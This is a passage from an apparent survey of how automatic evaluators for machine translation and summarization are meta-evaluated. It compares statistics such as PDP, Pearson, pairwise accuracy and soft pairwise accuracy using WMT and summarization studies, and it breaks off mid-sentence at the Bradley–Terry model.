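| | Pooled Pearson | Within-item Pearson | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
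|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, second round | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| English–German, third round | 1 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Chinese–English, second round | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Chinese–English, third round | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

PDP does best overall, and calibrated accuracy ranks the experts lower than PDP does every time. Pooled Pearson also does fairly well and ranks one set of annotations first. This is unsurprising, because experts agree on which passages got bad translations as well as on which translation of a passage is worse. The test therefore supports PDP over accuracy more strongly than it supports PDP over pooling. The sentinels are stronger evidence for preferring PDP to pooling.

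Another test adds noise to the human scores and measures how far each statistic falls. If $\theta(Y, X)$ is the agreement between the true scores $Y$ and another set $X$, the loss is

$$\frac{\theta(Y,Y)-\theta(Y,X_{\text{noise}})}{\theta(Y,Y)-\theta(Y,X_{\text{random}})}$$

where $X_{\text{random}}$ contains scores drawn at random from $Y$. A loss of 0 means that the noise did no harm, and a loss of 1 means that the noisy scores agree no better than random guesses. Dilanni and Deutsch tried four kinds:

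| Noise | Result |
|---|---|
| A random amount added to every score | Pooled Pearson and PDP lose least |
| One score replaced by an extreme value | Pooled Pearson and PDP lose most |
| A fixed amount added to all of one system's scores | Pooled Pearson and PDP lose least |
| A random amount added to all scores for each passage | Only pooled Pearson loses anything |

The last row confirms that PDP ignores differences between passages. The row on system bias is harder to interpret. Dilanni and Deutsch count PDP's small loss as a strength because system-level statistics exist to detect such a bias. But a judge that favours one system's style will also tend to pick that system's answer for each prompt, and a user who checks only PDP may not notice. The measure of saved annotation proposed by Gao, Sicilia and Shi is even less sensitive to system bias. It takes two systems at a time and correlates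 their human and evaluator score differences across items, so a fixed bonus for one system has no effect. This is acceptable in their method because it uses human ratings to correct the evaluator's bias, which ordinary automatic evaluation does not do.

PDP's sensitivity to extreme values can also change rankings on real data. In the 2024 English–German set, annotators marked 39 translations as too garbled to analyze, at 25 points each. An evaluator that flagged these 39 and called every other translation perfect would have a PDP of 0.459, which is higher than XCOMET's 0.443 and would have ranked first. Its calibrated accuracy would be only 0.431, the same as BLEU's.

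Dilanni and Deutsch regard outliers as manageable, since a researcher can find them by inspecting the data and cap the scores. A garbled translation compared with a flawless one has 625 times the weight of a minor error, and a cap at −10 would reduce this to 100 times. But the choice of cap can change the ranking, so anyone who reports PDP should also report the result without the few worst outputs.

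## Ranking whole systems: from Pearson to soft pairwise accuracy

A developer comparing two translation systems needs an evaluator whose average scores put the better system first, even if it often misjudges single translations. WMT therefore also ranks evaluators on whole systems, where the agreement statistic compares two lists of roughly 10 to 20 average scores. With lists this short, one or two unusual systems can decide the result. On WMT's English–German data from 2019, the evaluator YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human scores of 22 systems, but −0.01 without two of those systems.

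WMT has changed its system-level statistic three times. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, trace the reasons:

| Years | Statistic | Why WMT adopted it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Spearman | Makes fewer assumptions about the data than Pearson | Ignores how far apart two systems are |
| 2014–2020 | Pearson | Takes the size of differences into account | One outlier can dominate |
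| 2021–2023 | Pairwise accuracy | Matches how people use evaluators and limits outliers | Ignores size again |
| From 2024 | Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) | Takes account of how certain each difference is | Harder to interpret |

Spearman correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which can be a problem even with three systems. Suppose their human scores are 80.0, 79.9 and 70.0. One evaluator swaps the first two and outputs 79.9, 80.0 and 70.0, which hardly matters. Another swaps the last two and outputs 80.0, 70.0 and 79.9, which is a serious mistake. Spearman is 0.5 for both, while Pearson is 1.00 for the first and −0.48 for the second. Macháček and Bojar raised this problem in 2013 and switched to Pearson a year later.

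### How one bad system can hide a useless evaluator

Pearson's sensitivity to size becomes a problem when one system is much worse than the rest. Here is an invented example with five systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 74 |
| Evaluator | 60 | 82 | 84 | 81 | 83 |

The evaluator recognizes that system 1 is bad, but its scores for the other four have no relation to the human ones.

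| | All five systems | Without system 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kendall | 0.40 | 0 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.70 | 0.50 |

System 1 contributes 324 of the 405 points in the numerator of Pearson's formula. The other statistics also rise when system 1 is included, but by much less. Someone choosing between systems 2 to 5 would learn nothing from this evaluator, although they might expect it to help because its correlation is 0.99.

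Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in the WMT data from 2019. They computed Pearson's correlation with and without outlier systems:

| Language pair | Evaluator | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German (22 systems, 2 outliers) | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Chinese–English (15 systems, 2 outliers) | YiSi-2 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
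| | BLEU | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Kazakh–English (11 systems, 2 outliers) | chrF | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| | BLEU | 0.95 | 0.91 |

YiSi-1 compares a translation with a human reference, while YiSi-2 compares it with the source text. On English–German, the outliers make BLEU look almost as good as YiSi-1. On the other two language pairs, removing the outliers reverses the order of the evaluators. YiSi-2 beats BLEU on Chinese–English only when the outliers are included, and the same is true of chrF on Kazakh–English.

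The usual way to find outliers is to count how many standard deviations a score lies from the mean. This works badly here because the outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. In the example above, system 1 is only 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues used medians instead. For human scores $s$, they computed

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|), \qquad z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

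and removed any system with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5. The median in the example is 72 and the MAD is 1.483, which gives system 1 a $z$ of −14.8. The rule looks only at human scores, because a system on which humans and evaluator disagree sharply may be an evaluator's mistake, and mistakes should count.

Removing outliers can still hide an evaluator's mistake. On Gujarati–English, most evaluators scored one poor system too high. Removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97 and YiSi-2's from −0.57 to 0.82. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers.

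The organizers of the 2019 task had found that correlations often fell, sometimes below zero, when they included only the best systems. This suggested that evaluators fail on high-quality translations. Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four systems along the human ranking and found that the correlations were unstable throughout, not just at the top. On German–English, BLEU and chrF each had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups share three systems. When four systems are about equally good, the correlation is mostly noise, and the same is true for summarization systems of similar quality. The falling correlations were therefore weak evidence that evaluators are less accurate on high-quality translations.

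### Counting correct decisions

A correlation also doesn't tell a developer how often an evaluator will pick the wrong system. Mathur and colleagues examined this for 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, human raters found one system significantly better in half of those pairs. When the difference was significant but below 3 points, the raters saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Many papers at the time claimed progress based on BLEU gains of one or two points.

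Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, argued that evaluators are most commonly used to compare two systems, so the best evaluator is the one that most often picks the system humans prefer. They ranked evaluators this way using 2.3 million human judgments of sentences from 4,380 systems, far more than WMT could offer. Their statistic is now known as pairwise accuracy (PA). *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) defines it as the share of system pairs for which the difference in human scores and the difference in the evaluator's scores have the same sign.

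Pairwise accuracy contains the same information as Kendall's $\tau$. Let $C$ and $D$ count concordant and discordant pairs of systems, and let $P = N(N-1)/2$ be the number of pairs. Averages over many passages almost never tie, so $D = P - C$. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{P} = \frac{C - (P - C)}{P} = 2\,\frac{C}{P} - 1 = 2\,\text{PA} - 1$$

The two statistics always rank evaluators in the same order, and neither requires a choice about how to handle ties, which is where the versions of $\tau$ for individual translations differ. Accuracy is easier to explain because it is the share of decisions that were right.

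WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021 partly to limit the influence of outliers. An outlier appears in $N-1$ of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/N$, and all pairs count equally. With 14 systems, one outlier affects a seventh of the result. But the change also brought back the problem that had led WMT to drop Spearman. An evaluator loses as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for preferring a terrible system to an excellent one.

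### How soft pairwise accuracy works

Researchers comparing two systems are supposed to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues argue that an evaluator's scores should also separate two systems about as clearly as the human ratings do, with little difference between them when the human ratings show no clear winner.

They measure certainty with a paired permutation test, which works like this for one pair of systems:

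1. Compute the difference between the two systems' average scores.
2. For each passage, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores. If the systems are equally good, it shouldn't matter which score belongs to which system.
3. Compute the difference in averages again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Thompson and colleagues use 1,000). The $p$-value is the share of repeats in which the difference was at least as large as the real one.

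A $p$-value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, one near 1 is strong evidence that the second is better, and one near 0.5 indicates no clear difference. The same test produces one $p$-value from the human scores and one from the evaluator's.

With four passages, there are only 16 possible combinations of swaps, so it is easy to check them all. Suppose two evaluators both score system 1 higher by an average of 1.25 points:

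| System 1's lead on | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 | Average | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1/16 = 0.06 |
| Evaluator B | 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1.25 | 8/16 = 0.50 |

For evaluator A, any swap lowers the average, so only the original arrangement reaches 1.25. For evaluator B, the average stays at 1.25 or above in all eight arrangements that leave passage 1 unchanged. Evaluator B's $p$-value is 0.50 because its preference for system 1 depends entirely on that passage.

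SPA compares the human and evaluator $p$-values for each pair of systems and averages the results:

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right)$$

Here $p^h_{ij}$ is the $p$-value from the human scores for systems $i$ and $j$, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the one from the evaluator's scores. Rounding every $p$-value to 0 or 1 would turn this back into pairwise accuracy. These four cases show how much the rounding matters:

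| Human $p$ | Evaluator $p$ | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the first two rows, the human ratings clearly favor one system, but neither evaluator's scores differ much between the two. Pairwise accuracy gives one evaluator full credit and the other none, although a few different passages could have reversed their preferences. SPA gives them nearly the same score. In the last two rows, the human ratings hardly separate the systems. One evaluator clearly favors the system that people slightly prefer, and the other, like the human ratings, shows almost no difference. Pairwise accuracy ranks the first evaluator higher, and SPA ranks the second higher.

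The last two rows are debatable. A $p$-value of 0.45 from the human scores may mean that the systems are equally good, or that the ratings were too few or too noisy to show which is better. In the second case, the confident evaluator may have found a real difference, and SPA penalizes it for being more precise than the ratings. Evaluators do tend to reach significance sooner than people. In the 2025 WMT data, Lavie and colleagues estimated how large a score difference had to be for an 80% chance of statistical significance. For GPT-4.1 used as a judge, 1.5 points were enough when they tested the judge's own scores, but it took 6.1 points before the human ratings were likely to differ significantly. For BLEU, the figures were 0.87 and 3.0. (They used different tests for the two kinds of scores, so the gap is only approximate.)

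SPA also depends on the size of the test set. With more passages, the $p$-values for any real difference move toward 0 or 1, and SPA approaches pairwise accuracy. An uninformative evaluator has no fixed SPA. If its $p$-value were 0.5 for every pair, its SPA would be about 0.5 if the human ratings separated all the systems clearly, but close to 1 if they separated none. An SPA of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret alone, and comparing SPA values across datasets is risky.

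### What the tests of SPA show

Thompson and colleagues compared the two statistics on six datasets from WMT 2022 and 2023. The 2022 English–German set had 14 systems, which make 91 pairs. The 21 evaluators ranked between 57 and 74 pairs correctly, for accuracies of 0.626 to 0.813. That range allows only 18 possible scores, so some evaluators had to tie. They received only 11 distinct scores, and five evaluators shared one of them. SPA gave each of the 21 a different score.

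SPA also separated evaluators more reliably. Each cell in the next table gives the number of evaluator pairs with a statistically significant difference:

| | Pairwise accuracy | SPA | All evaluator pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 108 | 163 | 210 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 150 | 177 | 210 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 88 | 133 | 190 |
| 2023 English–German | 171 | 206 | 276 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 180 | 224 | 300 |
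| 2023 Chinese–English | 186 | 229 | 300 |

The average increase was 31%, with the largest gains on the two datasets where pairwise accuracy had found the fewest differences. Thompson and colleagues also dropped systems at random, 1,000 times for each setting, and compared each new ranking of evaluators with the ranking from all systems. SPA's ranking changed less than pairwise accuracy's on every dataset. When they reduced the number of passages, SPA also had narrower confidence intervals for the two strong evaluators they checked.

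They acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the evaluators, so none of these tests can show that SPA's ranking is more correct. Pooled Pearson also did well on tests of this kind, although it gave high ranks to evaluators that never read the translation. The case for SPA is stronger because its scores are close to those of pairwise accuracy. Removing the rounding of $p$-values left the ranking similar but made the differences clearer, as expected if rounding mainly adds noise.

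The 2025 results fit this explanation. Lavie and colleagues computed both statistics for 45 evaluators, and no evaluator's two scores differed by more than 0.033. SPA sorted the evaluators into 20 groups and pairwise accuracy sorted them into 10. The few reversals in ranking were mostly small and far from the top. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Aya Expanse beat Command R7B under SPA, 0.576 to 0.568, but lost under pairwise accuracy, 0.550 to 0.575. Although SPA averages passage scores, which is not how BLEU and chrF normally compute a system's score, each metric's results under the two statistics differed by no more than 0.006.

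Gao, Sicilia and Shi list three criteria for an agreement statistic: whether people can interpret it, whether it separates evaluators and whether its rankings are stable. SPA separates evaluators better than pairwise accuracy does and gives more stable rankings, but it is harder to interpret. A reasonable compromise is to rank evaluators by SPA and also report pairwise accuracy, so that readers know how many decisions were right.

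### Good on systems, poor on passages

The contrast between GPT-4.1 and chrF in the 2025 WMT results was part of a wider pattern in which large language models led on whole systems and simple reference-based metrics led on individual passages. The figures are averages over the 14 language pairs with references, with ranks in brackets. Evaluators share a rank if their results don't differ significantly.

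| | Systems (SPA) | Passages (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref (judge with reference) | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 (judge) | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |

An evaluator can rank systems well and individual passages badly because random errors cancel out in an average. Suppose an evaluator prefers the better system's translation on only 55% of passages. If its errors are independent, it will still prefer that system on more than half of 200 passages about nine times out of ten. Systematic errors remain in the average, so an evaluator that consistently gives one system's style a small bonus may order most translations correctly and still pick the wrong system.

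Ties probably explain some of the judges' low accuracy on passages. The source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of a passage the same score, had an accuracy of 0.193, so the humans tied only about 19% of the pairs. A judge that gives several translations the same round number is therefore wrong on most of those pairs, though its system averages can still be accurate.

References also matter. TASER-Ref prompts OpenAI's o3 model and shows it the reference translation. Without the reference, its score falls from 0.549 to 0.499 on passages but only from 0.846 to 0.833 on systems. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 had no references either. On the two language pairs where no evaluator had references, GPT-4.1 was in the fourth group on passages, with 0.496 against 0.528 for the best evaluator. The split therefore partly reflects which evaluators had references. Lavie and colleagues add that the 2025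 passages were longer, harder and fewer than in earlier years, so the result may not hold for other material.

### The same statistic with different systems

WMT tests evaluators on whichever translation systems were available that year, and this selection can matter more than the choice between pairwise accuracy and SPA. Some developers train their systems to score well on a particular metric, which makes that metric a poor measure of those systems' quality. Lavie and colleagues recomputed SPA without the systems most likely to have been trained this way. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU, which stayed at about 0.77. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. Lavie and colleagues warn developers against evaluating a system with a metric that had any role in its training.

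The kind of mistakes the systems make also affects the ranking. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) divided MQM errors into adequacy errors, which change the meaning of the source text, and fluency errors, which make the translation ungrammatical or unnatural. When the penalties for each class were added up separately, the better system on adequacy was the worse one on fluency in 26% to 33% of pairs.

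The overall human ranking follows whichever varies more between systems, adequacy or fluency. Suppose three systems lose 1, 3 and 5 points for adequacy and 2, 1.5 and 1 points for fluency. Their total penalties are 3, 4.5 and 6, so an evaluator that measures only adequacy orders all three pairs correctly, and one that measures only fluency gets all three wrong. Swapping the two sets of penalties would reverse these results. In the five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024 that Shayegh and colleagues studied, the average variance between systems was 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency.

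Part of this imbalance comes from the experts, who may consider adequacy errors more serious, and Shayegh and colleagues kept that part. To reduce the part due to the selection of systems, they built artificial ones. For each passage, they sorted the $K$ available translations by adequacy and gave the best to the first artificial system, the second best to the next, and so on. This produced $K$ systems with very different adequacy. Sorting by fluency produced another $K$, and the two groups together formed a balanced set. The table shows three of the 13 evaluators they ranked:

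| | Original: PA | Original: SPA | Balanced: PA | Balanced: SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1) | 0.862 (5) | 0.805 (7) | 0.815 (7) |
| MetricX, trained only on MQM | 0.862 (7) | 0.845 (8) | 0.833 (3) | 0.829 (3) |
| AdequacyX | 0.881 (4) | 0.866 (4) | 0.847 (1) | 0.833 (1) |

Whichever statistic is used, CometKiwi XXL beats this version of MetricX on the original systems and loses to it on the balanced set. Shayegh and colleagues attribute this reversal to CometKiwi's stronger preference for adequacy. On the original pairs that adequacy and fluency ranked differently, CometKiwi XXL matched the adequacy ranking 78% of the time and MetricX 58%.

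The explanation is plausible but incomplete. AdequacyX, which was trained on adequacy errors alone, rose to first place on the set meant to give fluency more weight. It agreed with adequacy on 65% of the disputed pairs, less often than CometKiwi XXL but more often than MetricX. The artificial systems may therefore have changed more than the balance between adequacy and fluency.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, make a similar criticism of the 2025 method. An artificial system that always gets the best or the worst translation is more consistent than any real one. Its scores vary too little from passage to passage, which distorts the $p$-values that SPA uses. They keep the real systems and give them different weights instead. If system $k$ has weight $w_k$, the pair $(k, l)$ counts in proportion to $w_k w_l$. They describe the balance as

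$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. A user picks a value for $\beta$, and an algorithm finds the weights that achieve it while staying as close to equal as possible.

With equal weights, $\beta$ was 0.995 for Japanese–Chinese in 2024, 0.78 for English–German in 2024 and 0.23 for English–German in 2021. WMT data therefore don't always favor adequacy, although the 2023 and 2024 sets had suggested that they do. The selection of systems can shift the balance either way from year to year. Shayegh and Kazemi no longer treat an even balance as the correct one, because nobody knows what a representative set of systems would look like. They suggest choosing the balance to suit the use, since a technical manual and a novel call for different priorities.

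They then ranked variants of MetricX and XCOMET at different values of $\beta$. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, the evaluators changed places repeatedly, while on the 2024 English–German data, their order stayed largely stable. They picked these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the results don't show how common such reversals are. Reweighting also can't create differences in fluency, and the Japanese–Chinese systems differ almost entirely in adequacy.

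Controlling the balance by holding $\beta$ constant did not make the rankings stable. For 11 WMT datasets, Shayegh and Kazemi left out one system at a time, ranked the evaluators again and compared the resulting rankings. The average Kendall's $\tau$ ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the dataset. Since $\tau = 2\,\text{PA} - 1$, a value of 0.67 means two such rankings disagree about roughly one pair of evaluators in six, even though they share all but two of their systems. The main cause of this instability is still unknown. Before relying on a narrow lead in a system-level ranking, a developer should leave out each system in turn and check whether the same evaluator still comes first.

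## Close and distant pairs in summarization and in language-model judging

The ranking of evaluators depends on which systems are tested, and one likely reason is that some pairs of systems are much easier to order than others. Statistics that count pairs usually weight all pairs equally. Suppose people score six systems, A to F, at 10, 11, 12, 30, 31 and 32. Evaluator P ranks them A, B, C, F, E, D from worst to best, and evaluator Q ranks them A, D, B, E, C, F.

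| | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|
| 9 distant pairs (a poor system and a good one) | 9 right | 6 right |
| 6 close pairs (two poor systems or two good ones) | 3 right | 6 right |
| All 15 pairs | 12 right | 12 right |
| Evaluator's top three | D, E, F | F, C, E |

P and Q both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.80 and a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.60. A developer who wants to discard the weaker half of the systems should use P, which never confuses a poor system with a good one. A developer who wants the single best system should use Q, even though Q ranks C, a poor system, second. Work on summarization metrics has mostly argued for giving close pairs more attention, while recent work on language-model judges has argued for giving them less.

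### Metrics that disagree about good summaries

In 2019, summarization researchers still chose metrics using human ratings from 2008 and 2009, when people rated summaries from systems competing at the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). Newer systems wrote better summaries than the best of those entries, but nobody had checked the metrics on summaries that good. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) had no human ratings of these better summaries, so it tested whether the metrics agreed with one another, since two metrics that rank good summaries in opposite orders can't both match human judgment.

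The study covered five metrics. Three of them were ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference; ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words in common; and JS-2, which compares how often each two-word sequence occurs in the two texts. All five agreed about equally well with the old human ratings of overall quality, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.35 to 0.40. Peyrard then used a genetic algorithm to produce 160,523 summaries, ranging from random sentences to the best that each metric would reward. The top group contained those that beat LexRank, a standard baseline, on at least one metric. These are the correlations between three pairs of metrics:

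| | All generated summaries | Human-rated TAC summaries | Top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

In the top group, six of the ten pairs of metrics were negatively correlated. Peyrard concluded that the old ratings couldn't show which metric to trust on modern summaries and called for new ratings.

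Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the analysis and offered a different explanation. They divided each document's summaries into thirds by average metric score, so that each group covered an equally wide range:

| TAC summaries | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
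| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| MoverScore and JS-2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

BERTScore and MoverScore compare word meanings as represented by a language model, while ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. The metrics disagreed at least as much about poor summaries as about good ones. On this evidence, metrics disagree whenever summaries are similar in quality, probably because such summaries are hard to rank.

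Peyrard had anticipated this objection. The top group covered 38% of the scoring range and the human-rated summaries only 35%, yet the metrics agreed well on the human-rated ones. The rule for choosing the top group may explain part of the difference. Suppose two metrics are unrelated and each places half the summaries above the baseline. Keeping every summary that beats the baseline on at least one metric removes those that fail on both. This leaves three equally large groups, which beat the baseline on both metrics, only the first, or only the second. Among the remaining summaries, beating the baseline on one metric correlates at −0.5 with beating it on the other. Such a rule lowers correlations even if the metrics work just as well on good summaries as on poor ones.

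Bhandari and colleagues found no negative correlations in the thirds they used. But they averaged only the statistically significant values, which leaves out many correlations near zero, so their figures are probably too high. Together, the two papers give good reason to expect less agreement on any set of similar summaries, but much weaker reason to think that metrics fail on good summaries in particular. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference summaries affects metrics, still cites Peyrard's result as showing that metrics diverge when output quality increases.

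### A different best metric on newer systems

For *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues had people rate the summaries that 25 recent systems produced for 100 news articles. Eleven systems were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write new ones). The researchers broke each reference summary into short facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6–1", and four crowdworkers marked which facts each system's summary conveyed. A system's score was the average share of facts that its summaries conveyed.

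MoverScore and JS-2 were the best metrics on the TAC data. On the new data, ROUGE-2 was best overall, and MoverScore and JS-2 had Pearson correlations of only about 0.1 with the human scores of the extractive systems. A researcher who chose a metric using the TAC ratings would have picked one of the worst for comparing these newer systems.

The researchers also recomputed the correlations for only the best systems, in smaller and smaller groups. On the mixed set of 25 systems, every metric's correlation with human judgments fell as the group shrank, and some became negative. But ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high on the abstractive systems at every group size, and the ROUGE metrics' correlations rose on the extractive ones. The groups were too small for significance tests, so these differences between system types may be due to chance.

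MoverScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.05 when extractive systems were compared by their averages, but 0.74 when their summaries of the same article were compared. Agreement is usually higher for averages. The pattern may have reversed here because the 11 systems had similar averages even though their summaries of any one article differed a lot, which would make the system pairs close and the summary pairs distant.

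### How uncertain the correlations are

With so few systems, chance alone can change which metric comes first. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, used bootstrapping to measure this effect. They drew systems and articles at random from the grid of scores, allowing repeats, until they had a new grid of the same size. They computed the correlation on the new grid, repeated this many times, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results.

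For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the system-level Kendall's $\tau$ could lie anywhere from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put as few as 9% of system pairs in the wrong order or as many as 54%. The interval was narrower on the 2008 TAC data, from 0.49 to 0.74, but those data cover 58 systems instead of 16.

Redrawing the systems as well as the articles matters because people will apply a metric to new systems. To check this, the researchers split the systems and articles into halves, computed an interval for one metric on the first half, and looked at whether it contained the correlation on the second. On SummEval, intervals computed by redrawing both contained that correlation 98% of the time. Intervals computed by redrawing only the articles contained it 70% of the time, short of the intended 95%.

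Two metrics can have a real difference even when their intervals are wide and overlap, since both score the same systems and articles. In a permutation test on the differences, BERTScore and QAEval, which checks whether a summary answers questions about the reference, beat other metrics in several settings. No other metric consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

Williams' test, the usual test for comparing correlations, did badly on an easy case. Deutsch and colleagues used it to compare ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that scored only a random part of each summary, and it almost never found a difference. Bhandari and colleagues had used this test on their 25 systems. Their finding that no metric was significantly better than the others on extractive systems is therefore weak evidence that the metrics were equally good.

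### Half a ROUGE point

A year later, in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) asked how well metrics handle the comparisons people use them for. They surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically beat the previous best by about 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, whereas systems in a meta-evaluation often differ by 5 or 10 points. They therefore computed Kendall's $\tau$ only over pairs of systems whose metric scores differed by no more than a chosen amount.

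| | All system pairs | Closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 on SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 (within 0.5 points) |
| ROUGE-1 on the 25-system data | 0.73 | 0.00 (within 0.5 points) |
| BERTScore on SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 (closest 20% of pairs) |

A $\tau$ of 0.08 means that ROUGE-1 ordered 54% of the close pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Most of its respectable overall correlation came from pairs that almost any metric would order correctly.

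These figures come from little data. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of them were within half a point, so 54% corresponds to 13 right and 11 wrong. A metric that orders 70% of such pairs correctly in the long run would score 54% or lower about 7% of the time, even if the pairs were independent. The human ratings are also uncertain. When the researchers ranked the systems by human scores on two random samples of articles, the rankings had a $\tau$ of about 0.8 to 0.85, which means they disagreed on 7% to 10% of pairs, probably mostly close ones. Some of ROUGE's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human ranking. The researchers acknowledge both problems and call the results their best estimates.

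Which pairs count as close also depends on the metric. The pairs that ROUGE-1 scores as close may not be the ones that BERTScore scores as close, so the method can compare two metrics on different pairs. This suits deciding whether to believe a gain of half a ROUGE point, but it is less suitable for choosing between metrics, which should be compared on the same pairs.

In the same paper, computing each system's metric score from all 11,490 test articles, rather than only the 100 that people rated, made the confidence intervals for the correlations 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on the 25-system data. Metrics take little compute to run, so there is no reason to use only the rated articles.

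*LLM-ReSum* (2026) widened the range of test material by comparing 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets from five domains, which reduces the risk of choosing a metric that suits only one kind of text. Narayanan's analysis of SummEval shows that how close a pair is also depends on who rates it. The expert ratings differ between systems, but the crowdworkers' ratings vary mainly from article to article, so far more system pairs would count as close by the crowdworkers' scores.

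### A judge with many wrong verdicts and the right ranking

Language-model judges can rank distant systems correctly even when many of their individual verdicts are wrong. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had nine language models answer 400 trivia questions. Thirteen evaluators (eleven language models and two simple text-matching rules) then marked each answer correct or incorrect. One of the rules, called "contains", accepted any response that included a reference answer. People agreed almost perfectly when marking these answers, so their marks were a reliable standard.

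On a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect agreement, "contains" scored 64 and the small model Mistral 7B scored 66, while GPT-4 Turbo scored about 87. Yet when "contains" and Mistral 7B ranked the nine models, their Spearman correlations with the human ranking were 0.99 and 0.98, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's.

A judge can do this if it makes the same kinds of mistakes for every system. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and also 40% of wrong ones. A system that answers a share $t$ of the questions correctly then gets an expected score of

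$$0.95\,t + 0.40\,(1 - t) = 0.40 + 0.55\,t$$

| System's true accuracy | Judge's expected score | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 62% | 74% |
| 60% | 73% | 81% |
| 80% | 84% | 88% |

The judge's scores are too high, but they put the systems in the correct order. However, the judge shrinks every difference between systems to 55% of its true size, so telling two similar systems apart takes roughly three times as many questions. Thakur and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, which differ enough that the judge can still rank them despite the smaller differences.

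A judge's ranking of systems is reliable only if its error rates are about the same for all of them. Gemma 2B, the judge with the lowest agreement, scored some models higher than people did and others much lower. Some judges also accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question, so a system that gave such answers more often would gain an unfair advantage.

### The Bradley–Terry argument

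Many judges compare two outputs instead of marking one at a time, and researchers often turn the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference:

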